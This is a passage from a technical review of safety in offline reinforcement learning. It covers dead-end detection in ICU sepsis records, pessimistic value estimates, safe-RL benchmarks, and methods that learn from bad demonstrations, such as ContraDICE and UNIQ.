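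A comparison between treatments further supports the conclusion. The researchers aligned the records of 74 patients who died and 77 who survived at each patient's first flag, red or yellow. The treatments these patients received had clearly lower estimated values than the fifth best of the 25 options. This suggests that better treatments were available, if the estimates for those other treatments are right.

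Fatemi and colleagues report that the estimates captured deterioration 4 to 8 hours before the observed clinical interventions. In the aligned records, however, the estimates turned downwards 4 to 8 hours before the first flag, just as doses of fluid and vasopressors rose sharply, so the flag came after doctors had stepped up treatment. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the treatments may have helped push some patients into dead ends. But the records would look much the same if doctors had stepped up treatment because they noticed their patients getting worse.

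### Tail risk instead of averages

Because an average can hide a rare disaster, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the distribution of returns for each treatment and average only its worst part, which is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With α = 0.1, the method draws 1,000 values from the estimated distribution and averages the lowest 100. The result can never be higher than the ordinary average, so a cap based on it is at least as strict as the original one.

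Killian and colleagues first compared the methods in LifeGate, a small maze with known dead ends. Across 10,000 runs of two bad policies, the tail version's warnings came three steps earlier on average.

They then used data from 6,188 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, of whom 836 died, and divided each stay into one-hour steps. The new method raised flags about 10 hours earlier on average. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a method separates patients who died from survivors, was 0.79 instead of 0.66. Chance would give 0.5.

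Earlier warnings came with many more false alarms. The table's last column is calculated from the 167 deaths and roughly 1,070 survivors in the test data. With α = 1, the method averages over all outcomes and gives the tail no extra weight.

| Method | Flagged among those who died | Flagged among survivors | Share of flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| New, α = 1 | 58% | 16% | 36% |
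| New, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| New, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 17% |

At α = 0.1 the method misses only 9% of the patients who died, but it flags about 900 of some 1,240 patients. Of those flagged, 17% died, compared with 13.5% of all patients, so the alarm would be of very little use on a busy ward. The version with α = 1 is more useful because it flags more of the patients who died than the original does, with about the same share of false alarms.

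Using the tail average probably explains little of the improvement. Every course of treatment returns either −1 or 0, so the true tail average depends only on the probability of death p. If p is at least α, the worst fraction α of outcomes are all deaths and the tail average is −1. Otherwise it is −p/α. With α = 0.1 and the threshold of −0.5 that Killian and colleagues used, a flag would mean a risk of death of at least 5%. With perfect estimates, the tail version would flag patients at a lower risk but would never change which of two patients ranked as the riskier.

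The better separation must come from better estimates, and the researchers' own comparison supports this. Learning the whole distribution raised the original score from 0.66 to 0.77, as did adding only a penalty that makes the learner pessimistic about rarely tried treatments. Using both raised it to 0.79.

The new method also needed fewer deaths to learn from. The full training data contained 627 deaths. With a tenth of the data, or about 63 deaths, the new method still scored 0.68, while the original fell to 0.54. But both databases come from the same Boston hospital and cover overlapping years, so the second study does not show that the method would work elsewhere.

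### Sicker patients receive stronger treatment

Doctors give more drugs to patients who are more likely to die. A learner can adjust for this if the record shows how ill each patient was, but doctors also respond to things that nobody writes down.

Suppose 100 patients have identical-looking records, but 50 of them are much sicker than the rest. A high dose of some drug cuts the risk of death from 60% to 50% in the sicker half and from 10% to 5% in the other half, so it helps both groups. Doctors who can tell which patients are sicker give the high dose to 40 of them and to 10 of the others.

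- With the high dose, 20.5 of 50 patients die on average, or 41%.
- Without it, 10 of 50 die, or 20%.

A learner that sees only the records would put a stricter cap on the high dose, 59% compared with 80%, and would warn doctors against the better treatment. More data of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found this bias in practice. The learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment because patients who received more of it died more often. A modified learning method reduced the bias.

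More recently, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) trained policies on the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. One policy appeared to improve on doctors' decisions (p = 0.0002), and the result passed a standard check for unrecorded confounders. But when Rhee subtracted the part of the rewards that patients' initial condition predicted, the estimated gain fell by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29).

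Confounding does little harm when dead-end discovery is used to warn that a patient is close to death, because that warning should reflect how ill the patient is. It matters more for the method's other use, warning against a particular treatment, because that warning is a claim about cause and effect, and confounding can make a helpful treatment look harmful.

Fatemi and colleagues reply that, before their first flag, patients who died and patients who survived had very similar estimated values and similar scores on a standard measure of organ failure. They take this to refute the idea that the two groups were different from the start. But the objection is about differences the hospital did not record, and the comparison leaves those out. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about individual treatments.

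### When doctors stop treatment

Some patients die after their doctors and families agree to stop life support and provide only comfort care. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, point out that MIMIC-III has no labels for these decisions. A lower vasopressor dose may mean that the patient is recovering or that the staff have switched to comfort care.

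To test a model that imitates doctors, Ren and Liao raised the lactate level in patients' records and left everything else unchanged. High lactate is a sign of shock, and guidelines call for more support as it rises. The imitator reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high levels. A second model, which could not see earlier doses and gave less weight to common treatment patterns, increased treatment by about 10%. The imitator predicted doctors' doses far more accurately, which made it the better model by the usual measures.

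Dead-end discovery would probably also make low doses look deadly if support often stops shortly before death, even though the decision to stop came first. Fatemi and colleagues treat the last entry in the file of a patient who died as the death, but they note that it can be the moment when staff disconnect equipment or the patient asks for treatment to end. Their extra sampling gives these last entries more weight. Hidden severity makes high doses look more harmful than they are, but that bias won't necessarily cancel out the one against low doses.

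Withdrawing treatment also makes it hard to know whether a dead end was real. Each patient goes through only one course of treatment. If doctors stop treating everyone who seems beyond help, all of those patients die, and nobody can learn from the records whether some could have lived. Fatemi and colleagues cite clinical notes to confirm that dead ends exist. In one case, a nurse was already writing about a possible move to comfort care during the four-hour step when the patient's estimated values collapsed. The note shows that the staff's judgment matched the model's estimates, but not that death was unavoidable.

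If doctors responded to red flags by ending treatment, they would help cause the deaths the flags predicted, and those deaths would enter the next set of training data. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the system on its own to deny patients treatment, or reading a red flag as a proven dead end.

### Treatments and times that the records miss

The claim that better treatments were available depends on the estimated values of all 25 options in a given state, including some that doctors rarely chose there. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were probably extrapolating, and used medians to limit the effect on their estimates. Evidence about treatments that doctors often gave is more reliable because the records include their outcomes.

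The length of the time steps also matters. Averaging measurements over four hours can hide whether a patient's blood pressure fell before or after a drug was given. Sun (2026) compared several lengths in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* and found the best and most stable results overall with steps of one or two hours. In the simulated trial in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, models trained on fixed time steps adapted poorly when decisions came at irregular intervals. The usual tests on past records could not reveal this weakness because researchers had divided those records into the same fixed steps.

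### Tests beyond the original hospital

No published trial seems to have given doctors dead-end warnings at the bedside. Fatemi and colleagues did not test their flags at another hospital or ask clinicians to assess them. Related systems have gone further in testing, but they recommend treatments or detect illness rather than warn against particular treatments.

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to study a model that recommends when to add the drug vasopressin. According to a summary by Lesnick, the model recommended it for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The odds of death were 19% lower when treatment matched the model's recommendation, after adjustment for other differences.

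This evidence is much broader than one hospital can provide, but it still comes from doctors' past choices. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that the model decides better than clinicians. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, argues that survival depended more on how ill patients were when they started the drug than on the exact timing. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that such models assume there are no unmeasured confounders, "which is rarely true", and recommends treating most of their outputs as hypotheses to test.

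Hospitals can test alarms on current patients. Scientific American reported on a sepsis detection system that about 2,000 staff used at five sites, in more than 760,000 patient encounters. The results suggested earlier diagnosis and lower mortality. But that system only flags patients for doctors to examine, and the doctors choose the treatment, so its success is little evidence of whether warnings against specific drugs would work.

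The closest planned test involves the AI Clinician, a program that learned from hospital records to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors. According to a trial listing on Syfrah, off-duty doctors first reviewed its advice on batches of anonymised data, and the next stage was to run it in real time in four British intensive care units. The registry entry for that stage, *AI Clinician XP2*, gives a target of 64 participants and a completion date of June 2023, but it was last updated in February of that year and its status is "unknown". The trial's criteria exclude patients who are not receiving full active care and those whom doctors do not expect to survive 24 hours. This keeps most withdrawals of treatment out of the results, but it also excludes many patients to whom a dead-end warning would apply.

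## Offline agents that avoid whatever the data does not contain

Hospital records contain little about treatments that doctors rarely gave, so Fatemi and colleagues' networks had little basis for estimating their effects. An agent can deal with such gaps by avoiding every action that the records do not cover, and it then needs no examples of failure. If careful people keep away from a cliff, their records contain no steps over the edge, so an agent that avoids unrecorded actions will keep away from it too.

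This approach belongs to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour, without new trials. Without a special correction, however, offline learners tend to prefer actions missing from that record.

### Why untried actions look good

An offline agent can apply the Q-learning update to recorded steps, moving each estimate towards:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

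The maximum covers every action available in the next state, s′, including those that nobody took there. A neural network has to estimate the values of those actions by extrapolating from other situations. Some of its estimates are too high and others too low, and the maximum picks out the ones that are too high.

Suppose that ten untried actions are all worth 0, and that the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The highest of the ten estimates will then average about 0.77. The update passes this overestimate back to the steps that lead to s′.

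An agent that learns from its own trials would take an overvalued action, get a disappointing result and lower its estimate of the action's value. An offline agent cannot try the action during training, so the error lasts until someone deploys the agent. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes such extrapolation errors as a characteristic difficulty of offline learning. These errors are especially dangerous where failures are irreversible, because the actions missing from the data include those that people avoided for fear of the consequences.

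### A penalty for thin evidence

Pessimism means valuing an action lower the less evidence there is about it. In its simplest form, the agent subtracts a penalty from its estimate:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) − c / √n(s, a)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the record contains action a in state s, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The square root appears because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as much data halves the error. If c is large enough, the score is very probably no higher than the action's true value.

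With c = 1, the penalty reverses the order of these two actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Times in the record | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

A plain learner chooses A and a pessimistic one chooses B. If A really is worth 1.0, the pessimistic learner gets 0.1 less each time. It would choose A only if A had 45 observations with the same average. An action with no observations would have an infinite penalty, so in practice the algorithm gives it the lowest possible value.

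Pessimistic value iteration, an algorithm from *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), applies a penalty of this kind at every step. The value of an action includes the value of what follows, so even an action that is common in the data gets a low score if it leads to states the data hardly covers. The agent can therefore change course several steps before it would reach those states.

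Counting doesn't work for camera images or joint angles, because the same state almost never occurs twice. Practical algorithms instead keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, rule out rare actions, or search for the least favourable values that still fit the data. These methods all depend on telling familiar situations from unfamiliar ones, so they may fail to penalise a new hazard that looks like an ordinary situation.

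### Disasters too rare to appear in the record

Now suppose that action B causes a disaster once in 1,000 times. The chance that 400 trials contain no disaster is:

0.999^400 ≈ 0.67

So there is a 67% chance that the data contains no disasters from B, in which case B looks harmless and keeps its score of 0.85. If a disaster is worth −1,000, the true value of B is about −0.1, and a penalty of 0.05 is far too small to cover the difference. In the other 33% of cases, the data contains at least one disaster, the estimate falls to −1.6 or lower, and the agent rejects B.

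The penalty fails because c = 1 suits outcomes that differ by about 1, and this disaster is a thousand times larger. Raising c to 1,000 would give B a penalty of 50, and reducing that to 0.05 would take 400 million observations. An agent with such a high c would reject almost everything, while one with c = 1 in effect assumes that no such disaster exists. Pessimism therefore works best against dangerous actions that people avoided, and poorly against those that people routinely took without disaster.

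### Agents trained on the wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that pessimism can keep an agent safe even when its rewards are wrong. They replaced the rewards in existing datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents across all their experiments.

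One task uses a simulated one-legged robot called the hopper, which should move forward as fast as possible without falling. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. The true reward gives the robot points for staying up and moving forward, so the reversed reward penalises both.

The table shows results for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, on recordings of a moderately skilled hopper. A score of about 100 matches an expert, and all scores use the true reward.

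| Policy | Score | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | 44.3 | 457 |
| Copy of the recorded behaviour | 53.3 | 541 |
| ATAC, true reward | 84.8 | 808 |
| ATAC, all rewards zero | 94.0 | 1,000 |
| ATAC, random rewards | 92.3 | 999 |
| ATAC, reversed rewards | 91.5 | 998 |

The agents trained with wrong rewards fell less often than the agent trained with the true reward, and they hopped forward even when the reward penalised it. In another dataset, the recorded hopper moved at random and fell after 22 steps on average. ATAC, trained on that dataset with reversed rewards, stayed up for 959 steps but scored only 30.5.

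### Why the hopper stayed up

The recordings stopped when the hopper fell, and Li and colleagues deleted the final, falling step before training with wrong rewards. Falling therefore led outside the data, where a pessimistic learner assigns low values. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step under the reversed reward. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total of losing a point at every step forever is −100. If the agent values everything outside the data below −100, it will keep hopping and losing points rather than fall.

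The longest recorded hopper runs were also the most successful, a pattern Li and colleagues call length bias. The hopper therefore moved forward, because staying upright within the data required moving as those runs did. They illustrate length bias with a small grid that contains lava and a key. Recorded runs ended early if they touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Pessimistic value iteration reached the key with all three wrong rewards. An agent that copied the recorded actions did not, because a common action can still lead to a place where the recordings end.

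A sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves an implicit constrained Markov decision process. Every state-action pair missing from the data has a cost of 1, every other pair has a cost of 0, and the cap on total cost is 0. Li and colleagues prove that such an agent very probably visits only safe states if the data covers only safe states and some safe policy can stay within the data. For the agent to also perform well, whatever its reward, every policy it might choose within the data must be nearly as good as the best one.

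The first condition means that somebody has to recognise failures and remove them from the data. If the falls had been left in, the agent could have fallen and still stayed within the data. The experiments also used the true reward to choose how pessimistic ATAC should be. For each dataset and wrong reward, the researchers tried up to four settings and kept the one with the best true score. A designer who did not know the true reward could not choose a setting this way.

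### When staying within the data is not enough

Wrong rewards did much more harm in half-cheetah, a task with a two-legged runner. Its episodes always last 1,000 steps, so good and bad runs are equally long. On a mixture of mediocre and expert runs, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward but only 41.0 to 46.4 with wrong ones, while plain copying scored 67.9.

More varied data also weakened the effect. One hopper dataset combined the behaviour of many policies, which gave the agent many ways to act without leaving the data. Wrong rewards cut ATAC's score on this dataset from 101.5 to between 48.1 and 77.2. The agent still stayed up for more than 900 steps, compared with 197 in the recordings, so it became much worse at the task but only slightly more likely to fall.

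Deleting failures can also make an algorithm fail. Conservative Q-learning, another widely used pessimistic method, scored 81.4 when trained on recordings of a moderately skilled two-legged walker. With the falls deleted, it scored 2.1, even though it had the true reward. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable when no step marks the end of an episode.

Pessimism preserves whatever habits the data contains, including bad ones. Li and colleagues warn that an agent may keep social biases from its data, and that changing the rewards will not easily correct them. For the same reason, a pessimistic learner trained on hospital records would undervalue a good treatment that doctors rarely gave.

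### A benchmark of 38 tasks

The hopper's records contained no falls, but real records usually mix safe and unsafe behaviour. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark to test offline learners on such mixtures. Of its 38 tasks in three simulators, 29 use simple robots and 9 use cars. The robots have to avoid hazards or keep below a speed limit, and the cars have to avoid collisions, stay on the road and not speed. For the data, they trained agents under a range of limits on unsafe behaviour and kept more than 75,000 varied runs.

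They tested each method with three cost limits per task and divided each agent's cost by the limit, so 1 is the highest score that counts as safe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) notes that the limit applies to the average cost per episode. It therefore still allows some harm. In the largest group of tasks, the limits were 20, 40 and 80 units. If each unit stood for an irreversible failure, an agent counted as safe could have dozens of them in a single episode.

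The table lists average reward and then average cost in each simulator. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest in the task's data and 1 is the highest.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium (21 robot tasks) | Bullet Safety Gym (8 robot tasks) | MetaDrive (9 driving tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying all runs | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| Copying safe runs only | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
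| CDT, all runs | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CPQ, all runs | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |

Copying only the safe runs reduced costs to about a quarter but also reduced rewards, by more than half in the driving tasks. It kept the average cost within the limit on 23 of the 29 robot tasks, compared with 7 for copying everything.

CDT is a sequence model that takes a desired reward and a cost limit as inputs and predicts actions to match them. It earned the most reward of the four methods in both robot simulators, but stayed within the limit on only 14 of the 29 tasks. In the driving tasks, it earned as much reward as copying everything did, with less than half the cost. A learner given the cost of each run can therefore benefit somewhat from the unsafe ones.

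CPQ estimates both reward and cost pessimistically, which can be unreliable. In the driving tasks, it incurred almost no cost but also earned almost no reward. In a task where a robot car must press buttons, its cost was 12.5 times the limit. Liu and colleagues explain that a method of this type becomes reckless if it underestimates future costs and overcautious if it overestimates them.

The mixture of runs also affects safety. When the researchers removed the low-cost runs with the highest rewards, the highest-reward runs left were risky, and learners in Bullet Safety Gym usually incurred higher costs. Mislabelling some high-cost runs as low-cost and high-reward badly damaged CPQ's performance.

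### Training without the unsafe runs

Later results on these tasks mostly favour removing the unsafe runs. On the Safety Gymnasium tasks, a new method in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) clearly beat two established methods, but it did not clearly beat simply copying the safe runs.

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) compared methods on 15 of the tasks. Copying safe runs kept the average cost within the limit on 12 tasks. CDT, CPQ and a third method, which learned from all the runs and had a cost label for every step, stayed within the limit on between 2 and 5. The researchers then retrained CDT on filtered data for four tasks, and all 36 of the resulting agents stayed within the limit. On two of these tasks, CDT had exceeded the limit by nearly 50% when trained on all the runs. CDT aims for high rewards, and in mixed data the runs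 with the highest rewards are often the dangerous ones.

The filter has to keep or discard whole runs. An agent that copied safe segments, whether or not the rest of the run was safe, met the limit on only 2 of the 15 tasks. Haroon and Fleming argue that safety depends on avoidance manoeuvres that last many steps, and that selecting segments breaks these up.

A policy trained on data with no costly steps can still be unsafe. Li and colleagues deleted every costly step from 16 of the benchmark's datasets and trained ATAC on the rest. It stayed within the limit on 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialised method on each task. But in the four tasks where a robot must circle within boundaries, its cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. Similarly, Haroon and Fleming found that copying only safe runs of a simulated swimmer produced an average cost of 37, against a limit of 20.

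Some runs are safe only by luck. Liu and colleagues point out that a robot may happen to start with a clear path to its goal. A filter based only on outcomes will keep a reckless run of this kind, and the learner may copy it where the path is not clear.

### How much reward caution costs

An agent that learns only from safe runs loses much more reward on some tasks than on others. The table shows four of Haroon and Fleming's results, with reward first and then cost.

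| Task | Cost limit | Copying all runs | Copying safe runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 20 | 2,876 / 175 | 2,871 / 6 |
| Simple robot reaching goals | 25 | 17.5 / 37 | 10.4 / 13 |
| Simple robot pressing buttons | 25 | 7.5 / 51 | 1.6 / 20 |
| Robot car reaching goals | 25 | 15.6 / 22 | 10.1 / 9 |

The four-legged robot lost almost no reward by being cautious, because its data included runs that were both safe and fast. The button-pressing robot lost nearly four fifths of its reward. The robot car lost a third, even though copying all of its data already kept it within the limit.

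*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of this reward by using fast, possibly unsafe runs alongside cautious ones. It trains the agent to match the fast runs, but only through states and actions that a classifier judges to be within the range of the cautious runs. Unlike some other methods, it does not train the agent to move away from labelled bad behaviour. With ten runs of each type and the rest of the data unlabelled, it met the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks. A comparison method that also imitated how often the cautious runs visited each state met the limit on 32, but earned less reward in all three simulators.

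The researchers also tested DexDICE on a real wheeled robot that had to drive around two obstacles. One operator recorded 114 runs with a joystick, including ten fast ones and ten cautious ones. A policy that copied only the cautious runs reached the goal in 8 of 10 trials, took 36.0 seconds on average and was too close to an obstacle 3.8% of the time. DexDICE succeeded in all ten trials, took 16.9 seconds on average and never came too close. Ten trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

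Seo and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an ideal version of their policy very probably never enters the unsafe region. But the proof does not cover the trained policy, because it samples actions from a distribution that gives every action a nonzero probability. The method also performed poorly in simulation when it had only two safe runs, which were too few to show where the agent could safely go.

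## Simulated agents trained on bad demonstrations

On the offline benchmarks, agents usually became safer after researchers deleted the unsafe runs. But this also removes evidence of how crashes happen. Several methods instead keep the unsafe runs as negative demonstrations and train an agent to act differently from them. Researchers have applied this idea to collisions of physical robots and to language agents, but it is easiest to follow in simulated agents.

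*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes ContraDICE, an offline imitation learning method. In imitation learning, an agent learns a policy by copying recorded behaviour. ContraDICE also gives the agent examples of what not to copy.

### Close to the good runs, far from the bad ones

ContraDICE compares policies by their visitation distributions. A visitation distribution gives the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

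d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. A policy describes what a driver does at a red light, while the visitation distribution also includes how often the driver arrives at one. The distribution can therefore capture bad habits such as spending a lot of time close behind other cars.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

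KL(d ‖ g) = Σ d(s, a) log [d(s, a) / g(s, a)]

It is 0 if d and g are identical, and it grows as d puts more weight on things that are rare in g. Let g be the visitation distribution of good behaviour and b that of bad behaviour. ContraDICE looks for the d that minimises:

KL(d ‖ g) − α KL(d ‖ b)

The first term pulls the agent towards the good runs, and the second pushes it away from the bad ones with a strength set by α.

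Pushing away from something can make a problem hard to solve, because there are many directions in which to go. Here it doesn't, as long as α is small enough. Splitting up the logarithms turns the objective into:

(1 − α) Σ d log d − Σ d log g + α Σ d log b

The second and third sums are linear in d, so they tilt the objective's surface without curving it. The sum Σ d log d is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl. If α is less than 1, the whole objective is also convex, and a computer can find its lowest point by going downhill. At α = 1 the objective is linear, which still counts as convex. Above 1 the bowl turns upside down, and a downhill search can end at any of several points on the rim. Hoang and colleagues keep α below 1.

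In a task with many states, the agent can't choose d freely, because it reaches a state only through the actions that lead there. ContraDICE handles this by training a Q-function. It first trains a classifier to tell steps in the good runs from steps in a pool of good and unlabelled runs. If the classifier gives a step a 0.8 probability of coming from the good runs, that step is about four times as common in the good runs as in the pool (0.8/0.2 = 4). A second classifier gives the same kind of ratio for the bad runs. The two ratios determine how much each recorded step counts in training the Q-function. The final policy copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high Q-values.

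### Three actions in a single state

If there is only one state, d is simply the probability of each action, and the best d has an explicit formula. At the lowest point, a small shift of probability from one action to another changes nothing, which gives:

d ∝ (g / b^α)^(1/(1 − α))

For α = 0.5 this becomes g²/b, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The numbers below are invented.

| Action | Good runs, g | Bad runs, b | g²/b | Learned policy |
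|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

Even the good demonstrators chose C 10% of the time. The learned policy chooses it about 0.4% of the time, because C is typical of the bad runs. An agent that only copied the good runs would repeat their mistakes, so the bad runs help a great deal in this case.

Now suppose that C is rare in the good runs and almost absent from the bad ones.

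| Action | Good runs, g | Bad runs, b | g²/b | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.6999 | 0.217 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.41 |

The good demonstrators chose C 1% of the time, but the learned policy chooses it 41% of the time. This increase depends heavily on α. The policy would choose C about 4% of the time with α = 0.25 and almost every time with α = 0.9.

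The formula may be right to promote C if bad demonstrators avoid it because it is careful. But C could also be overtaking on a blind bend, which one good driver did once without crashing, while the bad drivers in the sample only tailgated. The formula treats the two cases alike, so an action can appear safe just because it is absent from the record of failures. The first term of the objective discourages the agent from leaving the good data, but the second does the reverse of pessimism by rewarding the agent for leaving the bad data, regardless of what lies outside it.

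In practice, ContraDICE uses estimated ratios, which may be less extreme than the true ones, and its policy can copy only what is in the recordings. Neither limit protects against a dangerous action that appears a few times in the recordings, and the classifiers have the fewest examples of such actions.

### What ten bad runs were worth

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets from nine simulated tasks. Four tasks use walking robots (including the hopper), four use a robot hand, and one takes place in a kitchen. In the walking tasks, the agent had one run labelled as expert and ten labelled as bad, which came from agents that moved at random or with moderate skill. It also had a large unlabelled set with 30 more expert runs among many poor ones. The other tasks followed the same plan.

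The table shows average scores over all 18 datasets, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a reference expert.

| Method | Labelled runs it used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the one good run | Good | 2.9 |
| Copying the unlabelled runs | None | 26.4 |
| SafeDICE | Bad | 19.5 |
| ReCOIL | Good | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE with α = 0 | Good | 78.8 |
| ContraDICE | Good and bad | 94.1 |

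The last two rows are the most informative comparison because they differ only in the bad runs. Adding those runs raised the score by about 15 points on average, though the gain varied a lot. In one task where the hand moves an object, the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1. In one version of the door-opening task, it rose only from 104.7 to 105.0 because there was almost no room left to improve.

For the two-legged runner, bad runs helped more when they came from a moderately skilled agent than from a randomly moving one. The moderately skilled agent's runs raised the runner's score from 48.6 to 77.6, while the random agent's runs raised it from 84.4 to 86.7. Random movement looks so unlike expert running that a learner can probably tell them apart without labels, whereas mediocre running is harder to recognise as something to avoid. The simulated ant showed the opposite pattern, so this may not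 hold in general.

SafeDICE is an earlier method by Jang and colleagues for learning from bad and unlabelled runs. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) explain in *UNIQ* that it combines the two sets, gives the bad runs a negative weight and trains the agent to imitate what remains. They object that what remains may not be worth imitating. If the unlabelled data is 40% tailgating, 30% speeding and 30% careful driving, and the bad runs show only tailgating, subtracting the tailgating leaves equal parts speeding and careful driving. The agent then learns to speed half the time.

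The large gap between SafeDICE and ContraDICE in the table is not a fair measure of this weakness, because ContraDICE had a labelled good run in every test and SafeDICE cannot use one.

Hoang and colleagues also varied the number of labelled bad runs. ContraDICE performed well with only one and improved with more, while SafeDICE gained little from additional runs. A third method, which the researchers adapted to use both good and bad labels, learned only the hopper task.

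These results concern skill more than safety. The bad runs showed clumsy behavior, and the scores measure how well the agent did its task, so the experiments do not show how often an agent would cause a rare disaster if the bad runs included one. The researchers also set α separately for each task. Developers can try several values in a simulator and keep the best, but they have to choose the right value the first time if one bad policy can do irreversible harm.

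### Avoidance without good examples

The idea of learning from failed demonstrations is older than ContraDICE. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour, and it normally starts from successful behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) looks for a reward function that makes the agent behave like the successful demonstrations and unlike the failed ones.

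Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues (2019), in *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent without successful demonstrations. The agent earned the normal reward for its task, plus a bonus for avoiding states that a bad demonstrator visited. It did not need to know the demonstrator's actions. The researchers trained demonstrators to walk into lava in a set of grid worlds and recorded 100 of their runs. In a three-dimensional street scene, they trained a demonstrator to leave the pavement and walk in the road.

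When the agent saw only images, the bonus for an image x was:

β / √N(x)

Here N(x) estimates how often the demonstrator had seen something like x, and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is the simple pessimism penalty with its sign reversed. The agent gains value where the demonstrations are sparse, because it is meant to avoid what the demonstrator did. As a result, a lava pit that no demonstrator ever walked into looks as attractive as any other unvisited place. If a grid has several lava cells, Venuto and colleagues suggest training a separate demonstrator for each, which is possible only if the designer already knows where the lava is.

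The agents learned faster than those trained with standard methods or some existing safety methods. But they still learned by trial and error in the simulator, where stepping into lava ended the attempt without a reward.

*UNIQ* moves the problem offline and also removes the task reward. It searches for a reward function that gives low values to the bad demonstrations, and for a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the two searches work against each other, because the reward function changes to make the expert look better than the agent, and the agent changes to catch up. In UNIQ, both searches increase the distance between the agent and the bad demonstrator, so Hoang and colleagues call the problem cooperative.

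The three-action example shows that distance from the bad runs alone is not a reliable way to choose a good policy. For the first set of bad runs, b = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the policy farthest from b by KL divergence always chooses A. For the second set, it always chooses C, even if C is reckless. UNIQ makes such extreme policies less likely by using a more general distance and encouraging varied behaviour, but the bad runs still don't show which alternatives are good.

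A large set of unlabelled runs fills part of this gap. Hoang and colleagues use it to estimate averages over bad behaviour, giving more weight to unlabelled steps that are more typical of the bad runs. They argue that, because of this weighting, the quality of the unlabelled runs does not affect the result in theory. But the final policy is a weighted copy of recorded actions, so in practice the recordings must contain some careful behaviour.

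*No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025) addresses the same problem with the same kind of cooperative training. Its method, UNIQ, also relies on unlabelled data in addition to bad demonstrations. The researchers report that both methods outperform earlier ones. They tested UNIQ on simulated robots that had to avoid hazards and obey speed limits, which makes these tests more relevant to safety than those of ContraDICE.

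### Finding the step that caused the failure

Most steps of a failed run may be sound. A driver who crashes after an hour on the road has probably stopped at every red light until then, so an agent trained to avoid everything in a recording of the drive would learn not to stop at red lights.

Good demonstrations solve part of this problem. If stopping at red lights is equally common in the good and bad runs, then g = b for that step, and g²/b equals g. ContraDICE therefore keeps such steps roughly as common as they are in the good data. A method without good examples can't make this correction and must rely on the unlabelled runs to contain the same sound steps.

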